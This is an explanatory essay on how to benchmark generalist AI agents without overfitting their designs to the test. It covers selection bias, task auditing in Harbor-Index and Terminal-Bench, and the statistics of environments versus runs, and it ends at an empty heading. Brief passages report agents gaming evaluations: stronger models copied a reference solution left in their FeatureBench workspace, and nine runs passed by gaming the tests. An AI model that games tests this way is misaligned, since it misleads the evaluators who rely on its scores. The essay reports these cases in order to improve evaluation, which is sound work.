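# Few tasks or many: how to benchmark generalist AI agents without overfitting their designs to the test

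## What benchmarks for generalist agents measure and how a design overfits them

An AI agent is a system that observes, acts over many steps and pursues a goal. A generalist agent is intended to act well in many kinds of environment, unlike a chess program, which acts in one. To compare agents, researchers run them on a benchmark suite, a collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and publish the scores. In the 2010s the tasks were often old video games; now they are mostly software, web and command-line work. Throughout this period, researchers have disagreed about which tasks belong in a suite and how many it needs. They disagree partly over money and labour, and partly over how far to trust the scores, because designers build their agents with the benchmark at hand, and a design that suits its tasks may do worse on others.

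### A game player and a terminal agent

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a neural network to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. The network took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated the reward to expect after each joystick action. The program usually picked the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Its reward at each step was the change in the game's score, and training moved the estimates towards the rewards it actually received.

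Each game is an environment, a world with rules that decide what an agent's actions do. The games ran on software that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced for testing agents. The software accepts one of 18 joystick actions, returns the next screen and the reward, and signals when the game is over. A task is one goal set in an environment, with a way of judging success. In Atari, the environment and the task are nearly the same, since each game has one goal, a high score.

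Most agents today consist of a language model and a harness (or scaffold), the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control logic. One common type works in a computer terminal. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as ones that make progress by running commands, reading the text output, and using it to choose the next command. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a widely used test suite for them, has 89 tasks, such as building the Linux kernel from source code. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated copy of a computer system to work in, tests that check the result, and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In one experiment in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2, a harness that passes the model's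 keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open between steps. The agent solved 21 of the 36 tasks that the researchers had set aside for development.

The two agents are general in different senses. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings on all seven of their games, but they trained a new network for each one. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained on one game could not play another well. Researchers still use one setup across many games. *Relative Value Learning* (2026), for example, reports a new learning method with one list of settings for 49 Atari games. A terminal agent is a finished system that attempts every task without retraining in between. To improve the score, a designer will therefore adjust a learning rate or a network layer for an Atari agent, but a prompt, a tool or a rule for retrying for a terminal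 agent. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a test of an agent is a test of harness and model together.

### What a claim of generality amounts to

A Space Invaders score is interesting as evidence about tasks outside the benchmark, since few people need a program that plays the game. To call an agent general is to claim that it does well on some population of environments from which the benchmark is a sample. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) call that population the target distribution in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. The agent's true score is $\tau = E[Y]$, the chance that it solves a task drawn at random from the population. A leaderboard reports the average over the $N$ tasks in the suite, $\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Y_i$. Xu, Thomadsen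 and colleagues (2026) analyse leaderboards this way in *SOTA or Luck?*, treating the tasks as independent draws from one distribution.

Treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample is an idealisation. The Atari benchmark came close, because Bellemare and colleagues found 123 games that met their conditions and drew 50 at random for testing. Nobody can sample terminal tasks this way, because no list of all possible ones exists, and people wrote the 89 tasks by hand. Without a random draw, one can still ask for something like the three properties that Bellemare and colleagues wanted in a test of general agents: the environments should vary enough to support a claim of generality, each should resemble situations that arise in practice, and someone other than the experimenter should have made them.

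It is often unclear which population of tasks a benchmark is meant to represent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) sorted 17 agent benchmarks by the breadth of the claim each could support. The levels were a single kind of problem, one task under changing conditions, any task in a domain such as web browsing, and work across domains. For many of the benchmarks, the researchers had to guess which level the makers intended. This matters because a design can be overfit to one population and well suited to another.

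### Three things that go by the name of overfitting

Whiteson and colleagues define evaluation overfitting as doing well on a test but not on the target distribution. It can happen in quite different ways.

An agent may have memorised the test. Test tasks or their answers can appear in a language model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks with a lookup table.

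Or the designers may have tuned the agent to the test. Whiteson and colleagues thought this the greater danger in reinforcement learning, where designers usually have a copy of the simulator. They can try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of encoding the screen, so they know the test well before the official run. In the extreme case, a designer writes the known best solution to a familiar problem into the program, which then beats every competitor that has to learn. STeP is a milder case. In 2024 it led the leaderboard of WebArena, a suite of web tasks, with a score of 35.8%. Kapoor and colleagues found that its designers had written procedures for the suite's own tasks into the agent. For instance, STeP reached user profiles on a copy of the forum site Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail as soon as the site changed its addresses.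 Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the designers had set out to handle a fixed list of tasks known in advance. In Whiteson and colleagues' terms, STeP was fitted to those tasks, not overfitted. Its score is misleading when read as a measure of skill on the web at large.

A whole field can also overfit without any one team doing so. *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them* (Langford, 2015), first posted in 2005, includes two examples. In one, ten people submit papers to a conference that accepts the one with the best result. In the other, researchers keep producing algorithms for the same old datasets for a decade. When a field by convention reports results on a small canonical set of tasks, the methods that happen to suit those tasks get published and copied, and the others get little attention.

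Design overfitting means choosing an algorithm, setting or harness because it suits the benchmark's tasks, so that the score overstates how well the design works elsewhere. It happens when a team tunes its agent on the benchmark, and when a field adopts the methods that score best on it. It is harder to detect than memorisation because the agent need not have stored any answers. A learning rate chosen for a good reason looks the same as one chosen only because it scored highest.

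### The best of twenty

Luck alone is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a team writes twenty variants of a harness and runs each once on the same 89 tasks, and every variant has an independent 50% chance of solving each task. The standard deviation of a variant's score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 89}$, or about 5.3 percentage points. The largest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, by the exact formula in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). If the team keeps the variant with the highest score, that score should therefore be about 50 + 1.87 × 5.3, or 60%. On 89 new tasks the winner's expected score is 50%, the same as that of the discarded variants. With four variants the winner would have scored about 55%, and with a hundred about 63%.

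Real cases break the assumptions, mostly in ways that shrink the effect.

- **Equal quality.** Selection bias is at its largest when all candidates are equally good, according to a proof in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026). If one variant is truly far ahead, it wins mostly on merit.
- **Independent variants.** Versions of one harness share most of their code and tend to fail on the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best falls from 60% to about 57%.
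- **Identical coin flips.** Anthropic's guide notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. If every variant solved half the tasks nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, the average would still be 50%, but the standard deviation would drop to 3.2 points and the best of twenty to about 56%.
- **New tasks from the same population.** If the new tasks are harder, the score falls for a reason that has nothing to do with luck, and in practice the two are difficult to tell apart.

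This example assumes a single run. If the results were literal coin flips, the team could expose the winner by running it again on the same 89 tasks, where its score would drop back to about 50%. Now suppose that each variant always solves or always fails a given task, and that which half it solves is an accident of its design. The best of twenty still scores about 60%, but it does so on every rerun because the harness does suit these 89 tasks. This is pure design overfitting, and only testing on new tasks can reveal it.

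Actual agents show a mixture of the two. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on *SWE-bench Verified*, a suite of 500 repair jobs from real software projects, and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was chosen. So a gain of two or three points may be noise that averaging over repeated runs would reduce.

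The size of the effect within one team's search depends heavily on the number of tasks. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed selection set, and then measured the final version on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The items were question-sorting and school-mathematics problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents that act for hours. Programs that search for better harnesses now use the same method of proposing a change and keeping it if the score rises. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that, with a large enough budget and a fixed set of tasks, such a search can raise the score while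 performance elsewhere stays flat or falls. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was lower than the best score seen during the search in 115 of 162 runs.

The same bias arises when the twenty variants come from twenty separate teams and the top score on a leaderboard determines the winner. Xu and colleagues estimated this bias at 0.9 points on *SWE-bench Verified*, where 173 entries competed and two tied for first place at 79.2%. That is far less than the ten points in the example, as expected with 500 tasks and entries of very unequal quality. But the record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The estimate also leaves out whatever each team gained by tuning its own entry on the same tasks. This selection bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

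### Depth and breadth

More tasks would help, but they cost money to run and take labour to maintain. A suite can use that money and labour to add depth or breadth. Depth is how well people understand each task, which depends on whether they have audited it, run it many times, found its flaws and recorded how humans do on it. Breadth is how many environments the suite includes and how much they differ.

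A benchmark can have many tasks and still be narrow. WebArena has 812 tasks, but they take place on copies of only six websites. Adding a thousand more on the same six would make scores less dependent on luck but would reveal very little about how an agent performs on a seventh. Running each task repeatedly reduces the noise between runs without removing any accidental fit between a harness and its tasks.

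Large benchmarks are expensive to run. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that one pass over the original *SWE-bench*, with more than 2,000 tasks and a limit of four dollars each, could cost over $8,000, and they suspect this is why agent results so rarely come with error bars. The same money would pay for ten passes over 200 tasks. Labour to check the tasks is even scarcer than money. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes *Terminal-Bench 2.1* as a revision that repaired 28 of the suite's 89 tasks, even though people had checked those tasks by hand before release. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had the wrong resource limits, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. A suite ten times as large would presumably contain ten times as many faults, and the same number of people would have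 to find them.

Researchers disagree about how to use a limited benchmarking budget. Some would use it on a small set of tasks, audited and rerun until it is clear what a score means. Others argue that a claim of generality requires tests in many diverse environments, and Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring agents on environments sampled from the target distribution. A third group cares more about whether designers have seen the tasks than about how many there are, and wants tasks that are hidden or newly made.

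## The case for a small, well-understood set of tasks

People who favour a small set of tasks point to how researchers use scores. One laboratory publishes a result, another compares its own agent with it, and later papers cite both as evidence of progress. These comparisons are valid only if everyone ran the same tasks under the same rules.

Atari results can depend heavily on which games researchers use and how they run them. About 60 games are available, and many researchers run only some of them to save computing time. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) compared DQN, the learning method of Mnih and colleagues, with Rainbow, a later method built on it, and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games. Two papers that use the same games may still run them differently. Many Atari games give the player several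 lives. By default, two popular software packages end an agent's episode when it loses one life, while two others continue until the game is over, and Castro found that this setting had a large effect on DQN's scores. Such details come to light when many people have worked with the same games for years. They would presumably stay hidden for longer in a suite of hundreds of environments that few people have run twice.

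A small set is also cheaper to run, so a university group can report results on the same tasks as a large company. And people can read through the agents' failures one by one.

### From 6,627 tasks to 82

Harbor-Index is an attempt to build such a set for language-model agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, first converted existing benchmarks to a common format, Harbor, in which every task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. They then ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model tried every task three times in each of two harnesses, Terminus-2 and the one its own maker supplies.

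The three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for 18 attempts per task. The hard tasks were those with at most six successes, which left 1,311 tasks, about a fifth of the pool.

A task that no agent solves may be too hard for current agents or may be broken, as the announcement of Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* explains. The Terminal-Bench team therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, audit each of the 1,311 tasks using the instruction, the tests, the reference solution and the records of all 18 attempts. Gemini checked whether everything the tests required followed from the instruction or the environment, and whether the difficulty came from the work itself rather than from something like an unstated number of decimal places. It accepted 307 tasks. When the team repeated the audit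 on 74 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, the two models agreed on 66, and Gemini never accepted a task that Opus had rejected. Gemini's mistakes therefore tended to be rejections of good tasks, which did little harm with so many candidates.

Fourteen reviewers with experience in the relevant fields then checked the 307 tasks against the same criteria. More than 110 passed, and three senior reviewers picked 100 of them for difficulty, variety and what the agents' behaviour on them revealed.

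The reviewers rejected about a third of these hardest candidates as broken. Four came from GAIA2, a benchmark that simulates events while the agent works. In all four, the events the tests depended on never occurred, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. The fault was in the Harbor conversion, not in GAIA2 itself. In a task from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software jobs, the tests required particular identifiers and log messages that the instruction never mentioned, so a correct solution failed. Selecting tasks only by their low scores would have kept both kinds of broken task.

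At least two senior reviewers then examined each of the 100 remaining tasks. A model checked actual attempts for correct work that the tests had failed and bad work that they had passed. People repaired the faults, ran the three models again and repeated the audit until little changed. In one benchmark, FeatureBench, they found that the agent's workspace contained the complete reference solution and that the stronger models had been copying it. The reviewers dropped tasks that they could not repair or that became too easy once repaired, which left 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

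The 48 passes over the full pool used 226 billion tokens and cost more than $300,000, or a little over $6,000 per pass. One run of the final set costs between $4 and $293, depending on the agent. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best score, 28.0%, at a cost of $178. The saving comes entirely from having fewer tasks, since GPT-5.5 cost about $2.17 per attempt on the final set, while attempts on the full pool cost about 94 cents on average across cheap and expensive models.

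This small set exists only because somebody first paid for a very large one, but they had to pay only once, and everyone else can use the result.

### Reading the failures

Terminal-Bench estimates that a person needs about ten minutes to read and label one agent run. At that pace, reading one agent's attempts at 82 tasks takes about 14 hours. Reading all of the roughly 318,000 runs on the full pool would take about 53,000 hours, or more than 25 working years.

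The team had a model re-examine 1,414 runs on the final set, inside each task's own environment. Only nine had passed by gaming the tests, and 39 had failed because of a fault in the tests or the infrastructure, so about 97% of the verdicts held up. The re-examination also revealed part of the reason for a gap between harnesses, which an average score would have hidden. Each model ran in Terminus-2 and in one other harness: Codex for GPT-5.5, Gemini CLI for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Code for the rest. Terminus-2 cannot show a model an image. When a model solved a task in only one of its two harnesses, the other harness beat Terminus-2 by 12 to 1 on tasks that required looking at a figure, a photograph or a game board, while Terminus-2 was slightly ahead, 39 to 37, on the rest.

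Close reading has limits, even on a small set. Six reviewers spent about 66 hours sorting 200 runs twice into 18 types of failure, and agreed so poorly that the team dropped six of the types.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

The strongest evidence that users find flaws in a shared set comes from Terminal-Bench. Its first version appeared in May 2025, and users soon reported problems. One task asked the agent to download a YouTube video, but a method that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defences. Terminal-Bench (2025) cites such faults as a reason for releasing version 2.0, which was checked much more heavily. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects in the new version too.

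*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed and led to version 2.1. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 16 had mismatches between instructions and tests, 12 were affected by outside changes, and eight had tight resource limits. Some had more than one fault. In a task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), work by Z.AI, an outside AI company, helped to fix 11 of the 28 tasks.

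The repairs raised scores by as much as 12 points. Solve rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to above 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. But the ranking of the agents barely changed. Across 19 agents, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means an identical order), and no agent moved by more than three places. The faulty version was therefore good enough for a rough ranking, but the faults affected how capable agents looked and how agents with similar scores compared.

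Software can't yet replace people in checking tasks across hundreds of benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues built an automated auditor and compared its flags with the final list of repairs. It flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed eight other faulty tasks (57% precision and 71% recall). These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the auditor had helped to draw up the list. The same workflow did better on 34 tasks from a development version of Harbor-Index, where reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags. But the reviewers also found an incorrect reference answer and two bugs in shared grading code that it had missed.

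Repairs undermine one of the advantages claimed for a fixed set, since scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 measure slightly different things. Buchanan and colleagues address this by numbering the versions, publishing what changed and running the same agents on both. From the results of 19 agents, they fitted a conversion that multiplies the old score by 1.04 and adds 2.1 points, so an agent with 60% on the old version would be expected to get about 64.5% on the new one. The conversion is rough, since Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness scored more than seven points higher than it predicts. Fitting such a conversion also requires running many agents twice, which few groups could afford on thousands of tasks.

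### Understanding instead of competition

Some researchers in reinforcement learning have a separate reason to prefer environments they understand. They think that competing for scores teaches little, however many tasks are included, because a score shows that a method worked but not why. Castro gives the example of SimPLe, a method reported to beat Rainbow at Atari when both had less than two hours of play to learn from. Another group then showed that Rainbow was significantly stronger when properly tuned, so the reported win had depended on Rainbow's settings.

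In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis about how it works. They compare scientific studies to animal research in which researchers time rats in a maze to learn how rats explore and remember, not because they want rats to run mazes quickly.

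Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add a statistical argument. They ran every pairing of eight standard learning algorithms and 14 classic environments about 334,000 times, so they knew the true results almost exactly. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what a researcher would have concluded from a typical number of runs. With fewer than 100 runs per pairing, the usual confidence intervals were unreliable. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more unless one algorithm won nearly everywhere, but many highly cited papers use one, three or five runs.

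As an alternative, they present an experiment in a small maze of four rooms, with a modest reward ten steps from the start and a larger one 17 steps away. They tested whether methods that encourage exploration improve an agent's behaviour everywhere in the maze or only along the paths it often takes. Methods that started the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour over much more of the maze. None of the methods came close to the best possible behaviour across the whole maze, which gave the researchers a new question. In their survey of 144 experimental papers from one 2022 conference, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained explanatory experiments like this one.

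Jordan and colleagues want researchers to stop treating benchmark results as sufficient proof, but to keep benchmarks as a check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment. They do not argue for small benchmarks, and one of their findings counts against a small set, since uncertainty about the best algorithm fell when they compared the algorithms on more environments.

Castro comes closer to arguing for a canonical set. He argues that the Atari games remain useful even though the best agents have little left to gain on them, partly because researchers and reviewers know them so well. But he also wants benchmarks to be diverse and researchers to tune on some games and test on others. He mentions Atari-5, five games chosen to predict results on the full set, only as a way to save computing, and notes that it is still meant for measuring performance, so he is defending the full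 set of some 60 varied games that people understand.

Both papers support depth, but neither supports smallness for its own sake. A small set helps in practice because a controlled experiment means running the same tasks many times with one thing changed. Buchanan and colleagues did this with the time limits in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, so Codex would look like the more capable harness on a leaderboard. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to five. Codex's advantage under the standard limits was mostly speed. Even with only 89 tasks, cost restricted this experiment to some of the agents.

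### How much 82 tasks can tell apart

The most obvious weakness of a small set is noise. GPT-5.5 solved 23 of the 82 tasks in Harbor-Index, or 28.0%. If the tasks were a random draw from some population, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.72 / 82}$, or about five percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.8 came second among the models with 17 tasks, or 20.7%, well inside that interval. Each agent also tried each task only once, so a second run might give different totals.

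Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps somewhat, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. In the figures published with the release, which differ slightly from the paper's, GPT-5.5 solved 20 tasks in Codex and 17 in Terminus-2, with 11 solved in both. Only the 15 tasks solved in one harness but not the other bear on the comparison, and they split nine to six. A fair coin tossed 15 times gives a split at least that uneven about 61% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the split would need to be at least 12 to 3, a gap of about 11 percentage points on the whole set. The harness comparisons for the other models were not significant either.

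Defenders can answer that the set still shows large differences. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download its trained parameters), solved seven tasks in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 23, a difference of more than three standard errors. Repeated runs are also affordable, since five passes with GPT-5.5 would cost about $890. They would reduce the effect of chance in single attempts, but not the effect of chance in which tasks ended up in the set.

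How well a benchmark separates agents also depends on how hard its tasks are. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, fewer than version 2.1, but they are harder, and the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is 12.7 points, compared with 4.9 on version 2.1. Measured in standard errors, the gap roughly doubled to about 1.75, which is still short of conventional significance for a single pass. A large pool has fewer informative tasks than its size suggests. Of Shi and colleagues' 6,627 tasks, 22% were so easy that the average score was above 0.9, and almost 15% were so hard that it was below 0.1, which means more than a third of the pool could do little to separate the agents.

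Harbor-Index has the same problem with its lower-scoring models. Six of its nine models solved between two and eight tasks, depending on the harness, which is too few to rank them.

### Whose failures chose the tasks

The difficulty filter may handicap Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Shi and colleagues kept the tasks that models from these three families mostly failed, so the filter removed tasks that only those models could solve and kept tasks that only other models could solve. This would most directly affect Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was used in the filter and is also one of the nine models in the final ranking. The ranked Claude and GPT models are successors of the ones in the filter, but they may well share some of their strengths and weaknesses.

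The filter is milder than it first looks. Each model had six attempts at each task, three in each harness, and a task passed if the three models together solved it no more than six times. A task that one model, such as GPT-5.4, solved every time therefore passed if the other two always failed. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still took the top three places, so the handicap did not reverse the ranking, though it may have narrowed their lead and hurt Gemini more than the others. One way to check is to filter the same pool with a different trio of models and see whether the ranking changes.

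The time limits favoured the same three families. To set them, the team first ran Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 24 hours per task, then allowed roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times what the fastest had needed, or three hours if all of them had failed. Open-weight models, which the team had not used to set the limits, ran out of time on 31% to 46% of tasks, compared with about 11% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The team argues that speed belongs in the score because people want an agent that finishes quickly. The choice of tasks probably lowered the three families' scores while the time limits lowered those of other models, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

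## The case for many diverse environments

An audited set of 82 tasks shows fairly exactly how agents do on those tasks. People who argue for breadth care more about how agents do on a new task, in an environment that nobody had in mind while building them. This argument predates language-model agents. In the 2000s, many reinforcement learning papers reported results on only a few simulated problems. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) criticised how researchers arrived at those results. A researcher would usually tune a method separately for each problem and publish the score of the version that did best. Readers never learned how much work the tuning had taken, or how the method would do on a similar problem without it.

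Relying on tuning is a bigger problem for agents that learn by acting than for programs that learn from a fixed dataset. The owner of a badly tuned photo classifier can retune it on the same photos, using only some more computer time. An agent that learns on the job has to try out settings there too, and it loses reward whenever they are poor. Tuning can also give the agent knowledge it should have found by exploring.

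### Sampling environments from a stated distribution

As a remedy, Whiteson and colleagues proposed the generalized domain, a set of environments with a probability distribution over them. For each run, the evaluator draws an environment from the distribution, then averages the agent's results over many runs. The idea comes from the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which they helped to organise. In a helicopter task from these competitions, the agent has to hover at a fixed point in wind whose speed is unknown and changes from run to run. Designers can practise with as many wind speeds as they like, but they cannot tune the agent in advance to the one used in the test.

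The distribution also makes explicit how general an agent is claimed to be. If it includes only breezes, an agent that crashes in a hurricane can't be called overfit. If users will fly in hurricanes, the distribution is at fault, and anyone can read it and object.

In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues showed what such a test can detect. They used tile coding, a learning method that divides the range of each sensor reading into cells and learns values for the cells. Normally the designer has to supply the range. They compared three versions:

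- an adaptive version, which widened its range whenever a reading fell outside it;
- a fixed version, whose range was wide enough for every environment in the experiment and therefore too coarse for most of them;
- a "cheater", which received the correct range for each environment.

One experiment used many variants of each of three classic problems, with rescaled readings, random disturbances and different starting positions. Each version of the agent was tested with 3,024 settings on 25 variants, and its best setting was then run on 100 new ones. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the cheater.

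On a single problem, the adaptive version would have had no advantage, because a designer can find the range by experiment and set it by hand. Even a carefully audited test cannot reward adaptability if it has only one environment. The experiment does not show that adaptive tile coding is better in practice, because the researchers acknowledge that they designed the distribution to favour it.

Nobody can write down the distribution of environments for terminal agents and most others built on language models. For such cases, Whiteson and colleagues suggested giving designers a few sample environments and testing the agents on hidden ones.

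### Scores in different units

Averaging scores across environments assumes that the scores share a unit. Suppose agent A scores 20 points in one game and 8,000 in another, while agent B scores 5 and 9,000. B has the higher average. If the second game counted points in thousands, A would have 20 and 8, B would have 5 and 9, and A would have the higher average, although neither agent had played differently.

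Whiteson and colleagues also compared agents by the probability that one outscores the other in a randomly drawn environment. The evaluator runs both agents in the same environments, counts each agent's wins, and uses a sign test to check whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce. To choose among thousands of settings, they treated each trial as a voter and each setting as a candidate, and picked the winner by Copeland's method, which favours the candidate that wins the most head-to-head contests. When they pooled all three problems, the setting with the highest average score did significantly worse head-to-head than the setting Copeland's method chose.

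Counting wins ignores the margin, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by a thousand. Whiteson and colleagues recommend this method for collections of very different environments. They prefer plain averages when the environments are variants of one real problem and the size of the reward matters.

### More environments or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford 100 runs. They could go to five environments with twenty runs each, or to fifty with two runs each. Write the score of run $j$ in environment $i$ as

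$$X_{ij} = \mu + E_i + R_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's true average over the whole population of environments, $E_i$ is how much better or worse it does in environment $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is the luck of one run. Let $\sigma_E$ be the standard deviation of $E_i$ and $\sigma_R$ that of $R_{ij}$. Averaging $m$ runs in one environment shrinks the luck but leaves $E_i$ untouched, so the variance of that average is $\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_R^2/m$. Averaging over $n$ independently drawn environments divides everything by $n$:

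$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}.$$

With 100 runs, the second term is $\sigma_R^2/100$ however the evaluator divides them among environments, so only the first term depends on the division. If $\sigma_E = 20$ points and $\sigma_R = 15$, five environments give a standard error of $\sqrt{400/5 + 225/100}$, or about 9.1 points, and fifty give about 3.2. With five environments, even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the error to about 8.9.

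Evaluators can underestimate their uncertainty if they count every run as independent evidence. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for there being only 20 tasks raised it to 7.3 points.

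Repeated runs help when an evaluator only wants to compare agents on the benchmark's own tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain on *SWE-bench Verified* takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36. But these runs only show the evaluator which agent is better on those 500 repair tasks, and the evaluator may still be wrong about which is better on another 500.

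### When environments cost money

On the argument so far, the best choice is always to run the agent once in each of as many environments as possible. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves this for a fixed number of runs on variants of a coding task. But the proof leaves out the work of building each environment, writing its tests and checking them.

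Let $c_E$ be the cost of one environment and $c_R$ the cost of one run, so that a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_E + m c_R)$ environments. Substituting this into the variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{(\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_R^2/m)(c_E + m c_R)}{B}.$$

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on $m$. One, $\sigma_E^2 c_R m$, grows with it, and the other, $\sigma_R^2 c_E/m$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which happens at

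$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_E\,\sigma_R^2}{c_R\,\sigma_E^2}}.$$

If an environment costs as much as 16 runs, the numbers above give $m^* = 3$. A budget worth 1,900 runs pays for 100 environments with three runs each, for a standard error of 2.2 points. On the same budget, running each environment once or ten times gives about 2.4 points, so the exact number of runs per environment matters little.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that, in real code-writing tests, the variance between runs of the same problem was 0.28 times the variance between problems. At that ratio, repeating problems became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five repeats were best when it cost about 88. If the true cost was ten times higher than 88 runs, using five repeats widened the error bars by 1.3% compared with the best number of repeats. If it was ten times lower, they widened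 by 9%. An evaluator can also repeat some problems more than others. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided 1,100 outputs per model between new coding problems and selected repeats. Their error bars were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

The two camps disagree partly because they assume different values for $c_E$, the cost per environment in the formula. People who favour small sets assume that a usable environment is expensive because it needs an audit, while people who favour large sets assume that a program can produce environments cheaply. Even if environments are expensive, spending the whole budget on repeats of a handful of tasks isn't justified unless $c_E$ is enormous.

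### Comparing two agents

Most leaderboard readers want to know which of two agents is better. For that comparison, $\sigma_E$ is the spread across environments of the difference between the agents' scores, so difficulty that lowers both scores equally cancels out.

Suppose each agent's scores have a spread of 20 points and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their scores then has a spread of $\sqrt{400 + 400 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 400}$, or about 12.6 points. With 100 runs for each agent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.0 points for five environments and 2.8 for fifty. Adding environments still helps, but less than in the single-agent case. The noise from individual runs does not cancel, so repeated runs become more valuable. At the same prices as before, the best number of runs per agent in each environment rises from three to about five.

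The cancellation fails when each agent has its own strong and weak environments. A design tuned to one group of tasks would produce this pattern, with a large lead on that group and none elsewhere. If two agents' scores are uncorrelated, the spread of their difference is 28 points, which is larger than the spread of either agent's scores. A small set of environments is therefore least reliable when someone has tuned an agent to it.

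### Faults that averaging leaves in place

Adding environments reduces random error, as the variance formula describes, but it does not remove the bias from broken tasks, which mostly push scores down. Suppose an agent would score 50% if all the tests worked, but in one environment out of ten the tests reject every correct solution. Its expected score is 45% whether there are 50 environments or 5,000.

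This lets us compare depth with breadth. With the numbers used above, fifty unaudited environments have a standard error of 3.2 points and a bias of 5, so their typical total error is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 5^2}$, or about 5.9 points. That is less than the 9.1 points for five flawless environments, but more than the 4.7 for twenty flawless ones with five runs each.

If the faults hurt every agent equally, the ranking stays the same, and it changed little when the Terminal-Bench team repaired its tasks. Faults that hurt some agents more than others are a bigger problem because they can change the ranking. For example, a test that requires a file name missing from the instructions favours whichever model guesses it.

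### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

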